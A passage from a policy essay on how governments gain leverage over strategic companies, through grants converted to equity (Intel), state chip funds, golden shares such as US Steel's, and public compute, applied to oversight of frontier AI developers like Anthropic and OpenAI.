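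Taiwan has restricted TSMC through law rather than through its shareholding. For years it limited which chips the company could make in mainland China, and it still reviews large investments abroad and tries to keep the newest production methods at home. The United States owns no shares in TSMC but has arguably changed the company's plans more than Taiwan has. In March 2025, after the US government had awarded it a $6.6 billion grant and President Trump had threatened tariffs, TSMC raised its planned investment in American factories to $165 billion. Taiwan got a world-leading industry and a huge profit on its shares, but the shares gave it little say over strategy, and it mostly did not seek any.

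### China's chip funds

China has spent far more and holds more of the ownership. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. That totals nearly $100 billion, or about two years of OpenAI's computing bill at the 2026 rate. The money came from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies, including the tobacco monopoly. The fund mostly buys minority stakes in chipmakers such as SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, and in their suppliers.

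The fund helped China build a large chip industry. In 2023 a new Huawei phone contained a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, about five years after TSMC began mass-producing chips of that generation. But China could not buy the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the Dutch government does not let ASML, their only maker, export them there. The state's voting power at SMIC could not solve that problem. A state-owned AI developer that could not import the best AI chips would be in a similar position.

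The state also had trouble controlling the people who spent its money. A state shareholder can dismiss a bad manager, but only after it learns what he has done. Tsinghua Unigroup, a partly state-owned group whose memory chip business had received money from the fund, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people who had run the fund, including its president, Ding Wenwu.

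### Conditions on American grants

The United States started with grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided more than $52 billion to support American chipmaking. Intel won the largest award. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay it up to $7.8 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The department paid in stages as Intel reached milestones, and could withhold or cancel the rest of the money if Intel failed to finish a project by a set date. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), from an Intel shareholder who is suing over what happened next, describes the agreement.

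The department was also entitled to a share of each project's cash flow above a set level, and it imposed rules on how Intel treated its workers. Intel could not use the grant for dividends or share buybacks, and it had to limit its expansion in certain foreign countries.

These conditions cost the government little compared with the investment they covered. In March 2024, the department proposed a grant of $8.5 billion, which it said would encourage Intel to spend more than $100 billion. Subsidising OpenAI's planned $856 billion of spending to 2030 in the same proportion would cost about $73 billion, roughly a thirtieth of the price of buying Anthropic.

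The government's influence over Intel came from the money it had not yet paid. By the end of June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion and had applied for another $850 million that it had already earned. Milestones work better for factories than they would for AI safety, because an inspector can see whether a factory exists, but it is much harder to write a milestone for careful research.

### Intel's grants become shares

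The Trump administration used unpaid subsidies to get shares in Intel. On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately because of conflicts of interest. The two men met at the White House four days later, and Intel's board approved the share deal on 22 August.

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the government agreed to release $5.7 billion of grant money immediately and another $3.2 billion as Intel carried out Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. In return, Intel issued 274.6 million shares at $20.74 each and set aside 158.7 million more at $20, which the government receives as it pays for Secure Enclave. If the government never pays, it still gets half of those shares. The whole purchase came to 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each, or 9.9 per cent of the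 company (Intel, 2025). Intel had already been awarded all of this money as grants, so the government committed no new funding.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the grant conditions that the department dropped in return.

| | Grant agreement, November 2024 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the main grant | In stages, as Intel met milestones | The remaining $5.7 billion at once |
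| Government's share of profits | Part of each project's cash flow above a set level | 9.9 per cent of the company's shares |
| Workforce rules | Set by the department | Only what the law requires |
| Dividends and share buybacks | No grant money may pay for them | Same |
| Expansion in certain foreign countries | Restricted | Same |
| Giving up control of the factories that serve other chip designers | Restricted below 50.1 per cent ownership | Allowed below 51 per cent, but the government may then buy more shares cheaply |
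| Votes | None | 9.9 per cent, which the government must normally cast as the board recommends |

Congress had written most of the surviving conditions into the CHIPS Act. The Commerce Department had added most of the conditions that were dropped, and it could remove them without anyone else's approval.

The second-to-last row concerns Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The government holds warrants to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but can use them only if Intel's ownership of the foundry falls below 51 per cent before late August 2030. Paisner values the government's original shares at $11 billion, or about $25 each. At that share price, the warrants would have gained the government about $1.3 billion, mostly at other shareholders' expense. By late October 2026 Intel's shares were worth about $95 each, so selling the foundry would have let the government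 gain roughly $18 billion from the warrants. The old agreement restricted a sale, whereas the new one makes a sale more expensive as Intel's share price rises.

Under the voting promise, the government may vote as it likes only if the law requires it, or when a proposal would breach the deal or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It also has no seat on the board (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The stake therefore makes Intel's directors more secure. If every share voted, opponents of the board would need about 55 per cent of the other shareholders' votes to reach half the total, because the government holds 9.9 per cent. Paisner argues that the directors could have issued non-voting shares but took the government's votes for themselves.

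In *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, law professor Tierney (2025) concluded that the government had surrendered its governance rights and turned conditional grants into permanent capital without conditions. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) similarly criticized the lack of safeguards for workers and taxpayers. Both go slightly too far, since the limits on foreign expansion remain, but they are mostly right about who decides what Intel builds.

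### What the government got from Intel

The government made a large paper profit on its Intel shares. They were worth as much as $61 billion in 2026 and about $41 billion in late October, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ's *The Trump administration's shareholdings span more than 40 companies* (2026, in Chinese), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Since August 2026 the government has been free to sell the shares it has received, but only through broad public offerings.

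The US government also showed how much pressure it could apply to a company in which it owned no shares. Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that board papers unsealed in the Paisner case describe a Commerce Department lawyer telling Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." The papers also include a warning that "rejection will have consequences" and a request that directors consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. The government got its Intel shares by using influence that came from the president's other powers and from the grants it had not yet paid.

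Officials have also reportedly pressed Intel's potential customers. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, writes that Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, pushed Apple's chief executive to use Intel's factories when he asked for a tariff exemption in August 2025, about two weeks before the government agreed to take its stake in Intel. Apple got the exemption. In June 2026 Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which reportedly surprised Intel's executives. The government did not need the shares to press Apple, but they now give it a financial reason to find Intel more customers.

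The deal may not last. Paisner is asking a court to cancel the shares, arguing that no law lets the government acquire them. The Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's business court to a federal one in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel had warned investors in a filing that a court, Congress or a later administration might decide that the deal was unauthorised.

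### Forty-one companies

Intel was one of the government's early purchases among many. In July 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) counted 30 deals. In late October, JRJ reported 43 deals covering more than 40 companies, and cited an estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that they involved about $30 billion. On 1 December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* counted 41 companies.

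Counts of the US government's shareholdings differ because no agency publishes an official list (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes warrants and unfinished deals, but leaves out investments by a federal development agency that Congress has authorised to buy shares. The stakes range from about 1 per cent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries to 35 per cent of a company competing for Venezuelan oil. Many come with loans or supply contracts, which can give the government more influence than the shares do. When the government bought into the rare-earth company MP Materials, for example, it also promised to buy minerals at a minimum price well above the market price.

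In December 2025 the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said that the government was not taking over the management of the companies in which it held shares, and that its shares had no votes (Bloomberg Government, *Hassett Likens US Company Stakes to Sovereign Wealth Funds*, 2025). The Intel shares do have votes, though the contract requires the government to follow the board on most of them. Hassett also compared the stakes to Norway's sovereign wealth fund, but that state-owned fund invests only abroad, so Norway rarely has to regulate the companies in which it holds shares.

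### Nvidia and the AI developers

Nvidia would be a far bigger target. Trump told the *New York Post* on 24 November that he had thought about taking a stake and that it was "probably not too late" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). A week later, officials told the news site Semafor that people should take the idea seriously. But Trump had not raised it with Nvidia, and nobody had announced a size, price or date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal*). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent warned against a stake (Charles, 2026, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*).

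The Intel method would be hard to repeat with Nvidia, which has no billions of dollars in pending grants for the government to convert into shares. If Nvidia were worth $5 trillion, a 10 per cent stake would cost $500 billion, more than fifty times what the government paid for its Intel shares. The administration could instead ask for shares in exchange for favours such as export licences. It may not need shares to influence Nvidia. Primack writes that Trump has already proved he can bully its board. CBS News reported that Trump personally owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares while he was pushing for the reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

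The Trump administration has discussed taking stakes in the frontier developers. On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public," making it a partner of the AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump expected to meet the large developers the following week. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, the meeting had not happened by mid-June. Bessent wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea.

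OpenAI was the exception, since it had suggested the idea itself. It had been talking to the White House for more than a year about donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman wanted every leading AI company to give 5 per cent (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). By early December no company had announced such a transfer.

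A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government almost no control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in the autumn, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. A fund that held it and paid out 5 per cent of its value each year would give each American about $9. The fund would have to sell shares to make these payments, because OpenAI loses money and pays no dividends.

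OpenAI might still gain from giving up a small stake. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026), published in *Tech Policy Press*, suggests that doing so could work as political insurance, costing a developer less than punitive regulation or a break-up. The public would then be getting its shares in exchange for weaker rules, though that exchange would not be written into the contract.

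### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill that would make each large AI company pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of its shares. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, according to the official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Existing companies would pay 90 days after the bill became law, and newer ones within 90 days of reaching the threshold.

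Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would place the shares in a fund under a seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides a chair and vice chair, the commission would have seats for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans.

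A company that does both AI and other business would have to separate the two within 90 days, so that the public's half share covered only the AI business. That is a very short deadline, given that AT&T took two years to give up its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in January 1982. Separation would also cut off Google's and Meta's AI businesses from the advertising profits that support them, so they would need outside money, as OpenAI does.

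Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. It would distribute 5 per cent of its value a year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Dividends could not cover this at present. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, the fund's half would be worth $875 billion, and 5 per cent of that is $44 billion. Companies pay the same dividend on all ordinary shares, so Anthropic would have to pay out $88 billion in total. Its annualised revenue in October was $81 billion, and it was not yet making an operating profit.

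The bill could also make it harder to start an AI company. An investor who bought 10 per cent of a start-up would expect that stake to shrink to 5 per cent once sales reached $200 million, and so would pay less for it.

Calling the levy a tax has a legal purpose, because the government must compensate owners when it takes their property but not when it taxes them. A court would have to decide whether taking half of a company's shares as a tax is really a seizure. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026), and it had not become law by December 2026. Altman told Sanders that he supported public shareholdings, but not a 50 per cent stake.

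### What half of Anthropic would buy

Anthropic is a good test of whether the bill would give the government control, because its founders and its trust each hold a single share that carries most of their power. According to the summary, companies must hand over shares "in exact proportion of the outstanding equity interests." That could mean half of every class, but it is unclear what half of a single share would be. A court might also decide that shares with no claim on profits are not equity interests.

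| How the law treats Anthropic's shares | Fund's part of the general vote | Directors the fund could elect, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| It takes half of the ordinary shares and leaves the founders' and trust's single shares alone | About 25% | None |
| The same, but the shares from Amazon and Google gain votes when the fund receives them | About 30% | None |
| It takes half of every class, including half the votes of each single share | 50% | Three, if any other shareholders support it |

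Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so a public fund that owned half of them would hold about 25 per cent. The fund's vote could be larger, because Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer gets them, though a tax may not count as a sale. Non-voting shares make up about 35 per cent of the company. If the fund's half of them gained votes, it would hold about 60 per cent of the enlarged Class A and 30 per cent of the general vote. In either case, the founders would still win every vote, and the public would own half of Anthropic but choose none of its directors.

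Under the third reading, the fund would have 25 per cent from Class A and another 25 per cent from half of the founders' share. With the support of a few other shareholders, it could win the three seats decided by the general vote. Only the fund and the trust would vote on the trust's four seats, and they would have to agree. If they couldn't, the sitting directors would normally stay.

Even then, the commission would struggle to block a harmful decision. The board and managers, not the shareholders, decide on training runs and model releases. With three of the seven directors, the commission could learn what the company was planning and argue against it, but it would need a fourth vote to stop it. If Sanders wants a veto over releases, the bill would have to create one directly or give the commission a majority of the board. Owning half of OpenAI's ordinary shares would not bring a veto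 either, because the Foundation would keep its right to appoint the directors.

### Would a government regulate its own company?

Kalash's main worry is that a government would treat an AI company more leniently if it owned part of it, with fewer investigations, weaker liability for harm and less scrutiny of its market power. If a new safety rule cut the value of a $1.75 trillion developer by 10 per cent, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose about $9 billion, and one with a 50 per cent stake would lose about $88 billion. Under Sanders's bill, the loss would also reduce households' yearly payments, which depend on the fund's value.

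Governments already profit from the companies they regulate through tax, so a small shareholding adds only modestly to their financial interest. The US government takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax. If a company earns $100, the government gets $21, and a 5 per cent stake would entitle it to about $4 of the remaining $79. A 50 per cent stake would add $39.50 and nearly triple the government's interest.

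This reply is fairly strong for small stakes, but a tax falls on OpenAI and its competitors alike, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it. Altman's proposal that every leading developer give 5 per cent would reduce this problem, although the government would still have a reason to protect the whole group from newcomers and free models. Unlike a tax, a stake also has a daily share price that politicians can boast about, and Primack notes that Trump regularly celebrates Intel's.

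China's tobacco monopoly, one of the Big Fund's investors, is an extreme example. It both regulates and sells cigarettes, and its profits and taxes are a major source of state revenue. China has been slow to restrict smoking, but the monopoly is probably only part of the explanation, because other countries without a state tobacco company have been slow too.

### Would politicians run it badly?

Lincicome, of the Cato Institute, objects that government shareholders misdirect companies and distort the markets around them. He points out that the rocket-engine business of L3Harris won its largest contracts three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in it. Investors have begun to buy shares in companies they expect the government to favour. A Cato analysis found that Intel would be worth $268 billion less if its shares had only kept pace with those of other chip companies for a year.

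That figure doesn't measure political distortion, as Lincicome partly accepts, because some of the gain reflects Tan's work at Intel. The government also wanted more missiles, so L3Harris might have won its contracts without the investment. TSMC is a counterexample to the general claim, but largely because Taiwan didn't try to direct the company. A government could use its votes as a shareholder to make an AI developer more careful, but a different government could use the same votes to make it less careful. For example, a president who thought the country was losing a race with China could use them to hurry a release.

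### Proposed remedies

Kalash would hold any stake in a separate public fund, away from the ministries that regulate AI or buy it. The fund would have limited or suspended voting rights, and any board members it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial task. Public ownership would not exempt the company from competition law, liability or safety rules, or guarantee it a rescue. These safeguards would reduce both dangers, but they would also remove nearly all the control that a shareholding brings, leaving the public with a financial investment.

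Sanders's plan would keep the shares' voting rights and rely on the commission's independence. Its members would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety and fair competition as well as financial solvency, and the ban on bailouts would limit the government's losses. But in 2025 Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had also designed to be independent. If a president can do the same to the AI commission, the White House would in practice control its votes.

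Lincicome wants Congress to set a timetable for selling the shares. He criticises a defence bill, still pending in August 2026, that would let the Pentagon buy stakes within certain limits. Selling the shares would remove the conflict of interest but would not restore the grant conditions the government gave up at Intel.

As an alternative to shares, Kalash also suggests requiring a developer that benefits from public computing, energy or contracts to allow safety testing, open its models to researchers and deposit its safety documents with a third party in case it fails. The CHIPS grants had similar conditions. Such conditions directly cover the decisions the public cares about, which a small shareholding does not. However, officials can bargain them away, as the Commerce Department did. A requirement to test models before release would be more secure in the law that provides the money than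 in a contract that the next administration can rewrite.

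## What can a golden share block?

A golden share gives a state control without requiring it to supply capital. The state holds one special share, usually with no claim on profits, and the company's charter or a contract lists the decisions that need its consent. Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares are a private equivalent, but they carry votes instead of vetoes. The US government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares but nothing for its golden share in US Steel, which lets it veto ten kinds of decision.

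A golden share's veto is stronger when the list of actions that need consent is in the company's charter rather than only in a contract. A company that breaks a contract usually owes damages, but the action still stands. A charter limits the company's legal power to act. Under US Steel's charter, an act without the required consent is "null and void" from the start, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. A court could therefore undo a forbidden sale.

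### British Telecom's special share

When the British government sold half of British Telecom in 1984, it kept a special share with a face value of £1. The company's rules stopped any one investor from holding more than 15 per cent of its shares, and the company could not change that limit without the government's consent. The government could also appoint two directors. These terms were enough to stop a takeover, but they gave ministers no say over telephone charges or investment. A new Labour government gave up the share in July 1997, while British Telecom was trying to merge with the American company MCI.

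Ministers did not always use their golden shares against bidders. Their share in the carmaker Jaguar was due to expire at the end of 1990, but they lifted the protection in 1989 so that Ford could buy the company. When BP took over the oil company Britoil in 1988, the Treasury could have used its special share to keep BP from controlling the board. BP gave undertakings about Britoil's business in Scotland, and the Treasury did not use the share.

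### The European court's test

Other European governments kept similar powers over companies they privatised, and the European Commission challenged these powers as barriers to the free movement of capital. In June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against Portugal and France but upheld Belgium's arrangement. In May 2003 it ruled against Spain and the United Kingdom.

France and Belgium both said they were protecting energy supplies, and the court accepted that aim in both cases. The cases differed in how the rules were drafted. Investors in the French oil company Elf Aquitaine needed a minister's approval before their holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and the rules did not state the grounds for refusal. Belgium's shares in two gas companies covered a short list of decisions, mainly selling pipelines or changing their use. The companies had to notify the minister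 but did not need prior approval. The minister had a strict deadline for objecting and had to give reasons based on energy policy, and a court could overrule the objection.

Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA came with a 15 per cent cap, like British Telecom's. Britain argued that the restrictions were ordinary company law, but the court disagreed because the state had approved the company rules that contained them.

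### US Steel's ten vetoes

Japan's Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for US Steel in December 2023, 40 per cent above the market price. President Biden blocked the purchase, but President Trump approved it in June 2025 after the companies signed a national security agreement and issued a golden share. The agreement is confidential, but Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the ten items in the charter filed that month.

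| Decision that needs consent | Until |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | No end date |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or leaving the United States | No end date |
| Cutting or delaying promised investment | No end date |
| Closing, idling or selling the steelworks in Granite City, Illinois | June 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other plant | June 2035 |
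| Going against government advice on trade cases | No end date |
| Buying an American company that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | No end date |
| Selling steel on the open market for less than 85 per cent of a price index, averaged over six months | No end date |
| Taking direct aid from the Japanese government | No end date |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| Changing where it gets steel and raw materials in the United States, with some exceptions | No end date |

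Some of the vetoes on the list work as duties. Nippon promised to invest nearly $11 billion by 2028, and the charter then required it to get consent to spend less. According to S&P Global (2025), David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, knew of no earlier case in which the government had demanded capital spending. He considered the other terms less unusual. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, often requires a company to keep operations in the country or accept a government-approved director.

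*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026), a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that a golden share is more flexible than those fixed conditions. If the market changes, the company can try to persuade the government not to use its veto.

The government used the share within three months. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would close the Granite City steelworks, which employed 800 people, and the administration refused its consent. The company had complied as of April 2026, according to the case note. But the protection for Granite City runs out in June 2027, after which the company can close the steelworks without consent.

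The company keeps control of any decision that the golden share's terms don't cover. The United Steelworkers union opposed Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel because it feared that Nippon would move work to non-union plants, which the golden share does not prevent, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). The share may still help the union in its contract talks, because the union need not bargain for protections that the government has already secured. But a company that cannot easily close plants may be more reluctant to promise higher wages.

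### China's 1 per cent shares

Chinese state funds have bought 1 per cent stakes in the subsidiaries through which technology companies run their services in China. Officials call these stakes special management shares. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The social media company Weibo has told American investors that a similar stake in one of its subsidiaries came with one of three board seats and a veto over some content decisions and future fundraising. A state fund took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

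According to Techdirt, TikTok has suggested that the ByteDance stake concerns only the subsidiary behind Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. A state director inside that subsidiary can learn about plans before the company carries them out, which a veto alone does not allow. It is hard to tell how much control the shares add, because Chinese regulators can already fine these companies, remove their apps or withdraw their licences.

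### What the veto costs other investors

Research on privatised companies gives only a rough answer. Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio found that governments still controlled 62 per cent of a large sample of privatised companies in developed countries at the end of 2000. Common-law countries, such as Britain, typically did so through golden shares. In a 2005 study for the European Commission, the consultancy Oxera concluded that such special rights could harm a company's performance. But governments often keep these rights in companies they also shield from competition, so the effect of the share itself is hard to isolate.

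A golden share lowers a company's share price partly by making takeovers less likely. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share on its own and has a one in five chance of attracting a bid 40 per cent higher, the premium Nippon offered. Its shares should be worth $108. If a golden share halves the chance of a bid, they should be worth $104, a loss of about 4 per cent. The loss would be smaller at Anthropic, where the founders can already vote down a takeover.

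US Steel's share price cannot show the golden share's effect, because the shares stopped trading when the purchase closed. Nippon paid the same $55 a share it had offered before the deal included a golden share, so Nippon bore the cost. *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) argues that financing costs would rise across the economy if such shares became common. An analyst quoted in Herald-Star (2025) expected the arrangement to deter some foreign investors in the long term. Both are forecasts, and there is little American evidence yet to test them.

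A veto over model releases might cost an AI developer more than a veto over takeovers. If a new model accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, each month its release was delayed would cost about $1.35 billion in sales.

### Five decisions at an AI developer

We can test how the US Steel list would apply to an AI developer by treating each data centre as a plant.

| Decision | Closest item on the US Steel list | Could the government block it? |
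|---|---|---|
| Sale to a foreign buyer | Selling a plant, or leaving the United States | Only in part |
| Moving data centres abroad | Closing, idling or selling a plant | Closing an American site, until 2035 |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Selling below 85 per cent of the market price | No |
| Cutting safety staff | Cutting base salaries | No |
| Starting a very large training run | Cutting promised investment | No |

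The ten items in US Steel's charter do not include a sale of the company by its parent. They bind US Steel itself, and the parent would be the one selling the shares. The golden share would stay in place under the new owner, and CFIUS could review another foreign buyer. Bauerle Danzman, writing before the charter's text was widely known, expected the share to give the government full control over any future sale.

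A developer could keep all its American sites open and still build every new one abroad. Many developers also rent their sites, and letting a lease run out is arguably not a closure or a sale. US Steel and Nippon have said that moving jobs out of the country also needs consent. The ten items do not mention this, so the rule may be in the confidential agreement.

The other three decisions fall outside the list. A price floor would prevent a developer from giving away a dangerous model but not from selling it at full price. The salary rule would let the company dismiss its whole safety team as long as the remaining employees kept their pay. The investment rule would make it harder for a developer to pause its expansion for safety reasons, because it would need permission to spend less.

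A list for a frontier developer would need different items. In plain words, the company could not do any of the following without the holder's written consent:

1. Recognise the votes of any foreign investor above 10 per cent of the total, or give a foreign investor a board seat or a copy of its model weights.
2. Train a frontier model or store its weights outside a list of approved countries, whether on its own computers or rented ones.
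3. Release a model, or put it to work inside the company, until independent testers have checked it for agreed dangers and the holder has had 30 days to object.
4. Let the number of safety staff, or the computing capacity reserved for them, fall below an agreed share of the research total.
5. Start a training run above an agreed size without a plan for testing the model and protecting it from theft.

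The first item limits votes to deal with shareholders selling to one another, much as British Telecom's rules limited holdings. The government already sees new models before release under its voluntary scheme, and the third item would let it block their release. The third item also covers internal use, because a model can do damage before any customer has it.

The fourth copies how US Steel's charter handles investment. The company first agrees to a level of spending, and the veto then applies to any cut. This partly solves the problem that a veto cannot raise a budget, but only if the company agrees to a reasonable starting level.

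The fifth needs a threshold that can change, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, a run just below a fixed limit in 2028 could produce a model as capable as one from a run nine times larger in 2026. Lowering a number fixed in the charter would need the company's agreement, so the charter could instead refer to a figure that a public agency updates.

Getting a developer to accept such a list would be difficult. The US government got its share in US Steel under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets it attach conditions to foreign purchases of American businesses. The buyer, Nippon, accepted the terms because it wanted the purchase approved, and it could have abandoned the deal. The government could not use this power on a developer that raised money only from Americans. It might be able to seek similar terms when a developer takes a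 large foreign investment or a state-backed loan.

### Three limits of a veto

A veto is much better at preventing actions than at producing them. A court can void a sale, but voiding a decision not to build a steel mill does not get the mill built. Bauerle Danzman doubts that the government could make Nippon keep its investment promise in a weak economy. It would be similarly hard to stop a developer that was running out of cash from cutting its safety budget. Some actions also cannot be undone. If a developer published a model's weights without consent, the publication would be legally void, but thousands of people might already have copies.

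The holder must also know that a decision is coming. The government learned about Granite City because US Steel announced the closure. A developer can start a training run without telling anyone outside the company, and can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. A single director, like the one that comes with the US Steel share, would help if the board discussed these decisions, but managers make many of them without the board. A useful veto over training would therefore need a duty to report and inspectors to check the reports.

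The third limit concerns who holds the share. US Steel's charter names Donald Trump personally. While he is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he has chosen. At other times, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. According to Spotlight PA (2025), the White House told reporters that the share belongs to "whoever the president is." Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to serve on CFIUS, considers the distinction mostly cosmetic, since both departments answer to the president anyway. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reports that Trump said he was "a little concerned" about who might hold the power after him.

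In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) passed the vetoes to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, and appointed a lawyer from the same department as the government's director. Both serve as long as they work for the government, unless the president decides otherwise.

A president who held a veto over model releases could use it for purposes other than safety. With such a veto, for example, the government could have withheld consent for Anthropic's next model until the company gave way in their dispute over military use. The British Treasury bargained this way with Britoil, though for a more benign purpose.

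American courts would offer limited protection. Under Section 721, they cannot review a president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. They can review the terms of an agreement, and the 2014 ruling in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* requires the government to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The *Harvard Law Review* note concludes that the US Steel share would probably survive a challenge. The share looks much weaker by the European court's standard, because the charter sets no deadline for the government's answer and does not require it to give reasons.

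The R Street Institute objects to golden shares in AI companies, arguing that government ownership of technology companies leads to stagnation and cronyism. But it uses the term for partial equity stakes, which carry different risks. A golden share usually gives the government no claim on profits, so it avoids most of the conflict of interest that comes with a large shareholding. Officials can still trade their consent for favours, so the risk of cronyism remains.

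Supporters of golden shares can reply that better drafting would reduce this last danger, for example by adding a sunset clause that ends the veto on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Jaguar's share had an end date, and so do the vetoes on closing US Steel's plants. A sunset clause limits how long a bad holder can do harm, but if Congress could not agree on renewal, a veto over dangerous models might lapse just as models became more dangerous.

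Another remedy is to give the share to someone other than the president. Some American companies already give an independent foundation a veto over important decisions, while managers hold the votes and investors receive the profits. OpenAI's foundation can also halt a model release. A public version could give the share to a body whose members served long, staggered terms and could be removed only for misconduct. In the United States the president might still remove them, as he did at the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. A private foundation is harder for a president to control, but voters cannot replace its members.

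Belgium's rules suggest a way to limit the veto, whoever holds the share. The holder would have to object within 30 days, give written reasons based on a published list of dangers, and defend them before a judge. A president could still block a model that helped users make biological weapons, but would struggle to justify blocking one because its developer had refused a military contract. The judge would need access to secret test results and enough expert help to understand them. The ruling would have to come within days or weeks, because a long lawsuit would delay the release as effectively as the veto itself.

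## What could publicly owned compute control?

Public compute is computing capacity that a public body owns or pays for and allocates to users. The state can attach conditions to its use, whereas a golden share lets the state block something a developer wants to do. The conditions matter only if a developer needs the capacity, and the public clusters of 2026 are too small for a frontier developer to need them.

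### Who owns, who operates and who allocates

| Form | Owner | Operator | Who allocates the time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned cluster | A public body | Usually a university or national laboratory | The public body | Isambard-AI, in Bristol |
| Purchased cloud time | A cloud company | The cloud company | The public body, for the hours it has bought | Part of the US National AI Research Resource |
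| Public share in a private site | A private consortium, though the state may own some of the chips | The consortium | Each side, for its own share | The EU's planned AI gigafactories |
| Cluster pooled among states | The member states together | A host institution or contractor | A joint board or the leading state | Europe's AI factories |

A state that only buys computing hours leaves residual control with the cloud company, which decides when to replace the chips, what else runs in the building and whether to renew the contract. A state that owns the cluster makes those decisions itself, but it also has to pay for new chips about every six years.

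### The size of the public programmes

Public bodies describe their programmes in chips, money or hours, so comparing them requires a common unit, usually the Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. Belfield estimates that a 1 GW site holds a million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt site opening today holds the equivalent of more than a million H100s, and the percentages below overstate the relative size of the public machines.

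| | H100 equivalents | Share of a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that trained Apertus, Switzerland's public model | 4,100 | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 0.5% |
| Largest EU AI factory | about 25,000 | 2.5% |
| Britain's target for 2030 | about 100,000 | 10% |
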